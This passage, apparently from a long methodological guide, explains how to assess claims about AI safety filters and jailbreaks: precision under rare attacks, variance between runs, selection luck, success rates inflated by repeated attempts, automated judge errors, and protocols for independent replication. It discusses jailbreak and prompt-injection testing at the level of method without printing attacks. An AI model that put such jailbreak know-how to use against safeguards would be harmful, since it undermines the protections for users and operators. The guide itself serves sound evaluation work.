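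A second NIST document, a draft on automated benchmark tests, was open for public comment until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that the draft asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what was tested. Singh's post gives neither, but readers can calculate both from its counts.

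### How rare attacks reduce precision

Singh reports a precision of 97.2%, the share of blocked prompts that are attacks, but that figure holds only for a test in which 74% of the prompts are attacks. If an application receives 10,000 prompts and 100 of them are attacks, FIE catches about 99 of them with its recall of 98.6%. With a false positive rate of 8%, it also blocks 792 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. Precision is then 99 / (99 + 792), or 11%, so eight of every nine blocked prompts are harmless.

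| Share of attacks | Attacks in 10,000 prompts | Caught by FIE | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73.8% (Singh's test) | 7,382 | 7,277 | 209 | 97.2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 986 | 720 | 57.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 99 | 792 | 11.1% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 799 | 1.2% |

Precision is uncertain because the false positive rate is. If the true rate is between 4.1% and 15.0%, precision is between about 6% and 20% when attacks make up 1% of inputs.

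The share of prompts that are attacks can also reverse the ranking. When it is 1%, FIE's F1 falls from 0.98 to 0.20. Prompt Guard's stays at 0.79 if it raises no false alarms, because its F1 then depends only on the fraction of attacks it catches. On that assumption, FIE has the higher F1 only when more than about 13% of prompts are attacks. So the F1 scores in Singh's table don't support a general claim that FIE is better, even if every count is right.

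Low precision may still be acceptable if a flagged prompt only goes to a second, slower check, since 792 extra checks may be only a small burden. If the filter shows users a refusal instead, the same 792 false alarms could make the product unpleasant to use. A post that advertises precision should therefore state what share of the test prompts were attacks, and preferably recalculate precision for a realistic share.

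### What a single run hides

Repeated runs matter little for a small classifier with fixed weights, and Singh's tests for version 1.18.0 of the *Failure Intelligence Engine (FIE)* check that its confidence scores stay the same to four decimal places. But the FIE page for that version says that the first scan has reduced coverage unless the user loads the models beforehand, and that individual layers can time out. FIE lists the affected layers with each result, so testers can find and rerun those prompts. If they don't, they could measure a lower recall on a slow computer than on a fast one.

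Filters that use a language model as the judge vary more, because the model may pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, and higher settings allow less likely ones.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured this variation in four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. He sent each model 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench at four temperatures, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices) at each temperature. That produced 70,080 answers. A separate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

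| Model | Requests whose label changed, all 20 runs | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |

A single differing answer out of 20 puts a request in the first column, so one run is more reliable than that column suggests. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge model, one run matched the majority result of five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some of the changes were also between refusal and partial help. With only two labels, the average share of requests that changed over the 20 runs fell from 24.9% to either 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which label the partial answers were given.

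At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same answer in all five runs to 154 requests, but Claude, the judge, added noise by labelling those identical answers inconsistently for nine of the requests. Larsen's study is good evidence that anyone measuring refusals or successful jailbreaks should run the test more than once. It is weaker evidence about safety filters, because he didn't test them and a model trained to answer only "safe" or "unsafe" may vary less between runs than a chat model writing a paragraph.

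Answers can change between runs even at temperature 0 because servers process several requests together. The mix of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and tiny rounding differences can change which token the model picks, after which the rest of the answer may differ. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of refusals to encoded prompts, found that only 12% to 58% of answers were identical between such runs. Verdicts changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases, and most changes cancelled out. Even so, the study's main measure of harm moved by 0.01 to 0.06 over four to eight repetitions per model. A two-point lead from one run of each filter could disappear in the next run, though a 34-point lead would not.

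Verdicts close to the threshold are the most likely to change. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined models that grade answers against a list of criteria, which is much like judging whether a prompt breaks a policy. One of them, Jev, graded the same answers five times. In two versions of the test on chemistry answers, 2.9% and 3.3% of verdicts changed at least once, and in every case Jev's average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.5 cut-off. Its overall accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.93 points. Another judge, Luna, gave the same verdicts twice on only 71 of 82 items. A developer can therefore get a stable total even when individual verdicts are unreliable, so a single prompt may not be good evidence that a filter fails.

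Hosted filters can change over time, which repeating a test on one afternoon can't reveal. The Jev study used the "latest" version in its main runs without recording which version that was. A stability test on the same day did record the version and found only one throughout, but a tester who uses the "latest" label for several weeks may be measuring two different models. Lapine (2026), in a release note for CrowdStrike's commercial filter AIDR, announced on 6 March that new detection models would apply automatically. The update reduced false alarms on harmless prompts containing words such as "ignore" and improved detection of disguised attacks. Results from 5 March and 7 March could therefore come from different filters under the same name and settings. Testers should save the date and any version number with each response, and run both filters in the same period.

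A neural network usually starts from random weights and sees its training examples in random order, so two copies trained on the same data can score differently. This doesn't matter if the claim is about one finished filter, because users get that exact copy. But a developer who claims that a training method works better should train several copies with different random seeds and report all their scores.

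### The best of many attempts

Developers usually try several versions and announce the one with the highest score, which reflects luck as well as quality.

Suppose a developer builds ten variants of a filter, all with a true recall of 80%, and tests each on its own sample of 100 attacks. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, or about 86%. Each variant has an 8% chance of scoring 86% or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten will is 57%. With 1,000 attacks per variant, the highest score would average about 82%.

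Developers more often test all ten variants on the same 100 attacks. The scores then tend to rise and fall together, so the gain from luck is smaller. But if the developer also adjusts each variant to fix the previous one's failures on those attacks, the score can rise much further than it would by luck alone.

PyPI lists 13 releases of FIE between 29 April and 2 June 2026, so Singh had many chances to pick the version that scored best. But picking a lucky version can't explain his result against Prompt Guard. If FIE's true recall had been 65%, scores on 282 prompts would have had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, and even the best of 1,000 equally good versions would have scored only about 74%. A filter fitted to the test prompts, or trained on copies of them, could reach 98.6%.

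Selection also affects rankings of many filters. Ten filters allow 45 pairwise comparisons, and at the usual 5% limit about two of them would appear significant even if all ten filters were equally good. Young corrected for this by dividing the limit by 45, to about 0.1%. For a developer with one favourite variant, the simplest remedy is to choose it first and then test it once on fresh prompts. The post should report the score from that second test, which in the example with ten equal variants is expected to be 80%.

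## Checking claims about a new jailbreak

A developer who builds ten filters and reports the best score gains a few points from luck. Repeated attempts can help someone announcing a jailbreak far more, because one success among many failures is enough for an impressive post. These posts usually include a transcript of one success, an attack success rate, or both. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, that count as successful under a stated rule. A goal is one harmful request, which an attacker may send many times and in many forms.

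### What one transcript proves

A transcript that others can reproduce proves that a named version of a model or filter failed at least once, which gives the developer something to fix. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call such evidence an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of success rates.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much one failure should change a reader's mind. Suppose the only question is whether a model can ever produce a certain harmful output, and the testing procedure would report a reproduced failure by mistake 5% of the time. One reproduced failure multiplies by 20 (1 / 0.05) the odds that the model can produce the output. A series of unsuccessful attempts barely changes those odds, because they could easily have missed a rare failure.

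The same transcript is poor evidence of how often the model fails. Suppose an attacker sends 520 harmful requests and one succeeds. By Kaur's formula, that result is about seven times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. A post that showed only the successful request would make the higher rate seem more likely.

One success can't show that a method is universal either. The claimant would have to choose a varied list of goals in advance and try the method on all of them, with several models. Showing that the method beats older jailbreaks requires comparing their success rates.

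### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft use a medical trial to explain the problem. If 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, doctors still need to know whether the new treatment will work better for future patients. The comparison would be worthless if the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the old one. An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of an underlying probability. Two such rates are comparable if the probabilities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and the tests measure them accurately ("measurement validity").

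For a jailbreak post, a reader can turn these conditions into four checks:

- Both tests use the same goals, or random samples of the same kind of goal.
- Both use the same definition of success.
- Both allow the same number of attempts per goal and combine the results in the same way.
- The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success, applies the definition accurately in both tests.

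The attackers' conditions also have to match. A method that its author tuned on the test goals has an advantage over one being tried on them for the first time.

A safe model can look vulnerable if the test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had written for a study of 17 jailbreaks. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the companies' policies don't forbid under any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented them as a failure to enforce the policy.

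The definition of success can change a result just as much. By Singh's figures, the JailbreakBench attacks had a 35% success rate against Llama Prompt Guard 2-86M when success meant passing the filter, but 0% when they also had to get a harmful answer from Llama 3.3 70B.

### What repeated attempts do to a success rate

Suppose a jailbreak works on 2% of attempts. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or 36%, so the chance of at least one success is 64%. A post could accurately give this jailbreak's success rate as either 2% per attempt or 64% per goal, with 50 attempts at each goal.

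| Success per attempt | At least once in 10 | At least once in 50 | At least once in 392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a comparison published in 2023, in which Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak succeeded on 89% of goals with Llama 2 13B Chat, against 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method could pick the most promising of 392 answers per goal, while the older one had only one answer. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. A fairer test would give the older method 392 attempts as well.

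Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues had allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal but had sent the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes answers vary widely, and 83% of the requests were judged successful at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, with a margin of four points, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, and the harmless requests in the set probably inflate both figures. Even so, the plain request, repeated equally often, is a baseline that every new jailbreak should beat.

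Readers can't always convert between the average success rate per attempt and the share of goals that succeed at least once, because goals differ in difficulty. Imagine 100 goals with an average success rate of 2% per attempt. If every goal has a 2% chance, about 64 will succeed at least once in 50 attempts. If half have a 4% chance and the rest have none, about 43 will. If two goals always succeed and the others never do, only two will succeed, however many attempts the attacker makes. In experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues, making the answers more random left the average rate per attempt at about 20% in most settings, but it gave more goals a small chance of success, so the share that succeeded at least once rose.

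Trying many jailbreak methods can improve an attacker's results, much as repeating one method can. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored 37 jailbreaks from 0 to 1. On GPT-4o, the best single method averaged 0.74, and most methods averaged below 0.4. An attacker who used whichever method worked best for each request would have averaged 0.95.

The rate per goal matters more for products where attackers can retry freely, and the rate per attempt matters more where the operator suspends accounts after a few suspicious requests. A post should therefore give both rates and the number of attempts.

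### Why automated judges overcount

Repeated attempts can produce thousands of answers, too many for most developers to read, so they usually use a program to score them. Many early scoring programs counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was useless to an attacker.

Souly and colleagues found this problem when they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4. The original paper gave as an example a truncated answer that seemed to contain dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues generated full answers to the same request, GPT-4 again began as if it would comply, but the rest contained no usable information. They print three such answers to one request, which is enough to discredit the example but not to calculate a corrected rate.

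Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal and how specific and convincing it is, each on a scale from 1 to 5. After rescaling the last two ratings to run from 0 to 1, it calculates:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A willing answer rated lowest on both qualities gets 0, the same as a refusal. A willing answer that is fairly convincing (4, rescaled to 0.75) but vague (2, rescaled to 0.25) gets 0.5.

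To test the judges, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to 17 jailbreaks and used the median rating for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, a search for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average, and a language model that checked only for refusals scored them 0.35 too high. StrongREJECT scored them 0.01 too high, and OpenAI's moderation service, which isn't designed for this task, scored them 0.16 too low.

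This is partly because jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. The methods that were best at preventing refusals also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions, and they reduced the quality of harmful answers from a model without safety training. An attacker can therefore avoid a refusal and still get a useless answer.

A judge's errors affect a success rate in a predictable way. If its recall is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false positive rate is the share of failures it counts as successes, then on average:

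reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make the comparison between them unfair. In their example, each model gives harmful answers to half of all attacks, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the expected success rates are 46% for one model and 60% for the other, a 14-point difference that comes entirely from the judge's errors. Those figures imply that the judge has a recall of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second.

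Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite from an earlier paper, a judge with fixed rules gave one jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### How accurate judges are now

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how far judges have improved. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on sets of 400 and 330 answers. JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, had the highest accuracy on both sets, at 92.3% and 95.2%. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%.

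The smaller set contains no refusals, so it tests the difficult cases. Human labelers marked 73 of its 330 answers as successes. Mu reports scores in enough detail to recover the counts for three of the judges.

| Judge | Counted as successes | Wrongly counted | Real successes missed | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 73 | | | 22.1% |
| JADES | 77 | 10 | 6 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 15 | 8 | 24.2% |
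| JailbreakBench's judge | 85 | 30 | 18 | 25.8% |

JailbreakBench's judge gives a success rate within four points of the human rate, but only because the false successes it counts and the real ones it misses partly cancel out. More than a third of the successes it counted were wrong. On answers of this kind, it overcounts when the true rate is below about 32% and undercounts above that. It would report about 13% for a jailbreak with a true rate of 2%, and about 75% for one that always worked.

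Mu is an independent researcher working alone, and the people who designed JADES also built the larger set. But JADES also led on the other set, so its designers' choice of data can't fully explain its lead.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic, concluding that judges do only slightly better than chance on answers to jailbreaks. Its researchers attacked four open-weight models, kept the answers that a small version of StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, evidently because the harmful and harmless percentages were swapped.) Four other judges then scored a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers from each combination of model and attack. HarmBench's judge was right on 45% of the answers Llama 3.1 8B gave to unmodified harmful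 requests.

The two studies differ mainly in the answers they tested. Mu measured 88.3% accuracy for the same HarmBench judge on the larger set, which includes refusals. One judge had already flagged every answer in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so the easy refusals were gone and the remaining harmless answers were the ones most likely to mislead another judge. The paper's figures apply to the answers that matter most in a jailbreak post, the ones a judge has counted as successes, but they don't estimate accuracy on a whole test run.

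Wrongly flagged answers accumulate when an attacker tries many times. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of flagging each harmless answer, then after 50 attempts it will report a success for 39.5% of goals on a model that never gave a harmful answer. *A Coin Flip for Safety* includes a method that makes up to 10,000 attempts per goal. In one comparison, that method had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That correction ignores harmful answers the judge missed, so it may lower the rates too much.

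Adding more judges doesn't reliably solve the problem. In that study, the judges were almost unanimous on some kinds of request and still wrong. Newer judges also disagree with each other. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that span several messages, the success rates from Qwen3Guard-8B and gpt-oss-safeguard differed by about 30% on two of the models tested. The safest check is for people to read a random sample of the run's answers, including some the judge counted as failures.

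### What a credible jailbreak post contains

Many of the details a reader needs are impossible to recover later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the success rates. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that researchers often leave out technical settings and that others then spend considerable effort reconstructing them. A credible post therefore includes:

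- the exact version of the model and of any filter, with the dates of the test
- the settings, including the developer's instructions to the model, the temperature, the maximum answer length and any compression of an open-weight model
- the list of goals, or a description of how the claimant chose them, and whether any of them helped to develop the method
- the number of attempts for every goal, including failures, and the rule for when to stop
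- the result of sending the plain requests equally often
- the scoring rule, the judge's version and its error rates against human labels, separately for each model and method
- the date on which the claimant privately told the developer, and the developer's reply if there was one

The claimant should contact the developer before publishing, so that the developer can fix the weakness before other people exploit it. The developer can also confirm the result, but it has a reason to understate the problem, so its silence or denial doesn't show that the claim is false.

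### Verifying a jailbreak without publishing it

Responsible claimants have a good reason to withhold the attack itself, but readers then can't reproduce it. Souly and colleagues point out that a jailbreak is more dangerous to share than a single answer it produced, because people can apply the jailbreak to any request. A trusted third party can test the method privately and publish only the outcome:

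1. The claimant puts the method, every attempt and answer, the settings and the scoring rule into one file, adds a random string, and publishes a hash of the file. As with a secret test set, the hash prevents later changes without revealing the contents.
2. The claimant sends the file to the developer and to a verifier who has no stake in the result. They agree on a publication date, and the developer keeps the affected version available for testing.
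3. The verifier checks the hash, then chooses new goals that the claimant hasn't seen. Before the first attempt, the verifier also fixes the number of attempts and the scoring rule.
4. The verifier runs the method and the plain requests equally often, and has people check a sample of the judge's decisions.
5. The verifier publishes the version, the dates, the number of goals and attempts, and the successes under each condition, but not the inputs.

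The new goals don't need to be very dangerous. Souly and colleagues chose requests that models refuse but that a non-expert could answer within an hour of searching the web. A verifier who did the same could also publish some of the answers, after removing anything that reveals the method.

The hash proves that the file existed on a certain date, but the claimant could have invented the transcripts in it. For a hosted model, the developer's logs can show whether the exchanges took place. The verifier also needs the developer's permission to test the model, because companies may suspend accounts that send harmful requests. This is one reason *A Coin Flip for Safety* covers only open-weight models. If the developer fixes the weakness before the verifier's test, a failed reproduction doesn't disprove the original claim. With an open-weight model, the verifier can test the same version at any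 time.

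## Replicating the result independently

A claim about a filter is usually easier to check than one about a jailbreak, because testers can publish the filter's verdicts without giving anyone a working attack. In an independent replication, people with no stake in the result measure it again without depending on the claimant's choices. Many useful checks don't meet this standard. For example, someone who reruns Singh's script still relies on his prompts, labels and settings.

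### Four levels of replication

Outsiders can repeat a test in four ways, each removing doubts that the one before leaves open:

1. In a rerun, they run the author's code on the author's data.
2. In a baseline check, someone other than the author configures the baseline.
3. In a new-data test, they use prompts that the author has never seen.
4. In an adaptive test, they study the filter and revise their attacks after each failure.

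A tester would rerun Singh's comparison by installing FIE v1.2 and checking whether it reproduces his counts. A match would rule out invented or miscounted results and settle which version Singh tested. The tester would also learn which attacks only one filter caught. But a rerun can't detect contamination, because a filter trained on the test prompts would score just as well the second time.

The best person to configure the baseline is someone who wants it to win, such as its maker or an experienced user. That person would match the false positive rates and split long prompts as the maker advises. Configuration can change a score a great deal. In *GuardBench*, Bassani and Sanchez (2024) gave Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, a policy text written for another filter. Its F1 on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, rose from 0.415 to 0.671.

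In *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis ran each filter according to its maker's documentation and published every prompt it used. Some filters expect the customer to supply a policy, so Artificial Analysis had to write one, and those filters' scores depend partly on the policy's wording.

Testing the filter on new prompts removes most of the doubt about contamination, as well as the advantage of picking the version that happened to do best on the old prompts. Young used 145 new prompts for this purpose, but the results were hard to interpret, because a lower score on new prompts may only mean that the attacks are of a different kind.

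An adaptive test measures how well the filter stops people who are trying to get past it. Singh did something similar when he wrote UnknownBench with FIE's code in front of him, but he was testing his own filter.

| Level | Doubts it removes | Doubts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | invented numbers, miscounts, unclear version | weak baseline, wrong labels, contamination |
| Baseline check | unsuitable settings, unmatched false positive rates | wrong labels, contamination, choice of prompts |
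| New-data test | most contamination, luck in choosing a version | whether the new prompts resemble real use, attackers who adapt |
| Adaptive test | untested resistance to determined attackers | false alarms among ordinary users, attacks nobody tried |

A higher level doesn't replace the lower ones. If a team writes excellent new attacks but runs Prompt Guard at an unsuitable threshold, its comparison is still unfair.

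### A protocol for a small team

Two or three people can carry out the first three levels, and add an adaptive test if they have time:

1. Freeze the versions. Save both filters' files with their hashes, and record all settings. For a hosted service, save the date and version with each response and test both filters in the same few days.
2. Write the analysis plan and publish it, or a hash of it, before the first run. The plan states the claim in one sentence, the target false positive rate, the number of prompts, how to count timeouts and unreadable verdicts, and what result would contradict the claim.
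3. Rerun the author's test. If the counts don't match, find out why before continuing.
4. Collect fresh attacks that postdate the filter's release, and check that they work on the model the filter is meant to protect. Two people label each prompt without seeing any filter's verdict.
5. Collect ordinary harmless prompts and hard ones that resemble attacks. Report the results for the two groups separately.
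6. Match the filters' false positive rates on the ordinary harmless prompts.
7. Run each filter at least three times if it uses a language model or a hosted service, and report how many verdicts changed.
8. Publish a row for every prompt with its label, both filters' raw scores and the verdict from each run. If an attack is too dangerous to publish, give its number and hash instead.

Any adaptive testing comes after these steps, so that what the testers learn about the filter's weaknesses can't influence their choice of prompts.

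The plan matters most when the result is close. A team that hasn't decided how to treat timeouts can count them as missed attacks or leave them out, and may choose whichever gives the more interesting result without intending to mislead anyone.

*Beyond F1* (2026), a comparison of programs that scan AI model files for security problems, illustrates the last step. Its public archive contains checksums for every test file, the scanners' version numbers, and the raw output and reviewed verdict for all 510 runs. A program calculates the summary scores from those records, which prevents typing errors in the scores. A reader who disagrees with a label can change it and recalculate the result.

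### How many prompts the team needs

By the rule of three, a team that finds no false alarms in about 300 harmless prompts can conclude with 95% confidence that the filter's false positive rate is below 1%. If the team finds one false alarm, it needs 473 prompts to support the same conclusion, and if it finds two, it needs 628.

A good filter can easily fail this test. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% would get through 300 prompts without a false alarm only 22% of the time. To have about an 80% chance of confirming that such a filter's rate is below 1%, the team needs roughly 2,000 prompts and can allow up to 12 false alarms. These numbers apply to each kind of harmless prompt separately, so 300 everyday instructions can't support a claim about medical questions.

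The number of attacks depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. Suppose one filter's true recall is 85% and the other's is 90%. The usual aim is 80% power, which means that the test would find a significant difference in 80% of repetitions. If each filter receives its own random sample of attacks, the number needed per filter is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² = 682

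The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. So the team needs about 680 attacks per filter, or 1,360 in total.

Sending the same attacks to both filters is much cheaper. The attacks that matter are then the discordant ones, which only one of the two filters catches. If 15% are discordant, the calculation becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.05² = 470

On average, the better filter alone would catch about 47 of those 470 attacks, and the other alone would catch about 23. The team won't know in advance what share of attacks only one filter will catch, but can estimate it from a small pilot. If the filters' mistakes were unrelated, that share would be 22% and the team would need about 690 attacks.

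Small differences take many attacks to detect. Telling 85% from 87% with separate samples would take about 4,700 attacks per filter, whereas a few dozen would be enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between FIE and Prompt Guard. All these figures assume independent attacks, so the team needs more if many share a template or a harmful goal.

### What makes a tester independent

A test's independence depends on who paid for it, who chose the prompts, who could prevent publication and whether the tester sells a competing product. Payment is a problem mainly when the payer can suppress a bad result. A company that commissions five tests and publishes only the best benefits from luck, as does a developer who announces the best of ten variants. A contract that lets the tester publish whatever the outcome removes this advantage. The company can still read a draft and correct factual errors,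 provided the tester decides the final text.

A tester with no financial interest in the result still depends on the claimant if they use the claimant's test set. A competitor can write a new test set, but it has a financial interest and can choose attacks that its own product handles well.

Many leaderboards are run by companies with a stake in the results. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* ranks detectors for several tasks, and the company's own Competitor Check comes first at handling mentions of rival companies, with a score of 0.67. The company chose the tasks and the detectors to compare, though the ranking may still be accurate. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) ranks other companies' language models for security. F5 sells security products, so poor scores could help it find customers.

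*AgentShield*, a benchmark for filters that protect AI agents, tries to use cryptography to verify results that vendors produce on their own computers. According to *AgentShield Benchmark*, a vendor first publishes a hash of its model. The benchmark's operators then release a random number that selects the test cases, and the vendor runs them and signs the results. This stops a vendor from picking easy cases or substituting another model afterwards. But all 537 cases are public, so the vendor could have trained the model on them before publishing the hash.

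The proprietary filter AgentGuard leads that ranking with 98.4 points and no false alarms. Only 65 of the cases test for over-refusal, so by the rule of three its false positive rate on such prompts could still be as high as 4.6%. The page doesn't name AgentGuard's maker, so readers can't check whether the operators have an interest in it.

Large companies may soon set a common standard for measuring jailbreaks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing a benchmark with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others to measure both whether a jailbreak works and what impact it has. These companies have the expertise and data to design a good benchmark, but it would also be used to test their own systems. An outside body would need to choose the prompts and run the tests for the results to be independent.

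Even independent testers may disagree. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for studies of whether different assessors get consistent results and whether organisations with good scores later have fewer security incidents.

### GuardBench, a benchmark from a public body

GuardBench meets more of these conditions than the company leaderboards do. Bassani and Sanchez built it at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which doesn't sell safety filters. They used published criteria to choose 35 of the more than 100 datasets they considered, then added five of their own. Their software downloads the data, runs any filter the user connects, and saves every verdict.

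Even a neutral evaluation can be contaminated, because the existing datasets are public and a filter may have trained on them. Bassani and Sanchez mark the filters that trained on a dataset's training portion. On ToxicChat, the two marked filters have the highest F1 scores, 0.822 and 0.816, while the best unmarked filter has 0.678. The marks cover only training that a filter's maker disclosed.

The benchmark also doesn't cover the claim that Singh made. Bassani and Sanchez left out jailbreaks and other adversarial attacks, and kept only the plain harmful requests from collections of such attacks. They also didn't test any closed commercial systems. So a developer can't use a high GuardBench score as evidence that a filter stops jailbreaks or beats a commercial system.

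IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that IBM's Granite Guardian filters took six of the top ten places, and describes GuardBench as a measure of how well filters detect harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreak attempts. That description is wrong, but the rankings can still be correct. IBM released these filters after Bassani and Sanchez published the GuardBench paper, so they couldn't have chosen the datasets to suit the filters. However, IBM could have used the datasets in training. It says it hadn't tested the filters on some of them before, but that doesn't rule out having trained on them.

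Readers also need to know who ran each leaderboard entry. On the software page, Bassani invites outsiders to get in touch if they want to submit results, and provides scripts for reproducing the published ones.

### Mozilla.ai's test of PIGuard and other open filters

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) makes much the same kind of claim as Singh, but against a real commercial system. It reports that PIGuard, an academic prompt injection filter originally called InjecGuard, had an average accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 77.2% for Lakera Guard. The lead came entirely from attacks, of which PIGuard caught 77.4% and Lakera Guard 53.2%. PIGuard also wrongly flagged 14.3% of ordinary harmless inputs, compared with 9.1% for Lakera Guard, so Li and Liu didn't compare the filters at the same false positive rate.

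In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai later tested whether PIGuard and nine other open filters could protect AI agents, which read e-mails and documents and call other software. The attacks came from the BIPIA collection, with 11,250 hidden in e-mails and 22,550 in tables. BIPIA has no harmless examples, so Mozilla.ai combined each set of attacks with the same 11,248 harmless prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix.

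Mozilla.ai published precision, recall and F1. From those figures and the size of each set, we can calculate the share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged. The e-mail and table results give nearly the same share for every filter below except Sentinel, which made so few detections in tables that its estimate from them is too rough to use.

| Filter | Recall, e-mails | F1, e-mails | Recall, tables | F1, tables | Harmless prompts flagged |
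|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 96% | 0.86 | 94% | 0.91 | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 0.87 | 2% | 0.03 | about 6% |
| Deepset | 100% | 0.78 | 100% | 0.87 | about 56% |
| Pangolin | 67% | 0.67 | 77% | 0.80 | about 32% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 0.63 | 9% | 0.17 | about 1% |
| Blocking everything | 100% | 0.67 | 100% | 0.80 | 100% |

PIGuard was the only filter that did well on both sets, although Sentinel was slightly ahead on e-mails. A program that blocks everything would get a clearly lower F1 than PIGuard, but the same F1 as Pangolin to two decimal places. Testing on one new dataset isn't enough, because a team that used only e-mails would have ranked Sentinel first without seeing how sharply its performance drops on tables.

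The false alarms are the main weakness in PIGuard's result. It flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts, more than Li and Liu had measured on their own mixture, which also included WildGuard data. Mozilla.ai used each filter's own verdicts and didn't match their false-alarm rates, so we can't tell from the table how PIGuard would compare with Harm Guard at a 1% rate. The harmless prompts were chat messages, not e-mails or tables, so a filter could have done well even if it treated every table as an attack.

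PIGuard was also trained on part of the same benchmark: Li and Liu list BIPIA's training portion among their training data. Mozilla.ai used the test portion, which avoids exact reuse, but PIGuard had still been trained on examples in the same format, and other filters in the table may not have been.

Mozilla.ai ran the filters with its own software library, so it has an interest in promoting the library but no obvious reason to favour PIGuard. Miller reports in *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* that the researchers heard of the result in an e-mail from Mozilla.ai's chief executive, which suggests that they didn't take part. The test code is public. The test is good independent evidence that PIGuard detects injections in e-mails and tables better than most open filters, but it doesn't confirm the claim about Lakera Guard, because Mozilla.ai tested no commercial system.

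Mozilla.ai also tried two language models as judges of whether an agent had called the right function, and neither was reliable on 13,054 examples. When given sample judgements, one of them, FlowJudge, had an F1 of 0.5 in each of three runs. Someone comparing only these scores would have missed that its verdicts often changed between runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.26 for each pair of runs.

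### FAR.AI's test of four frontier models

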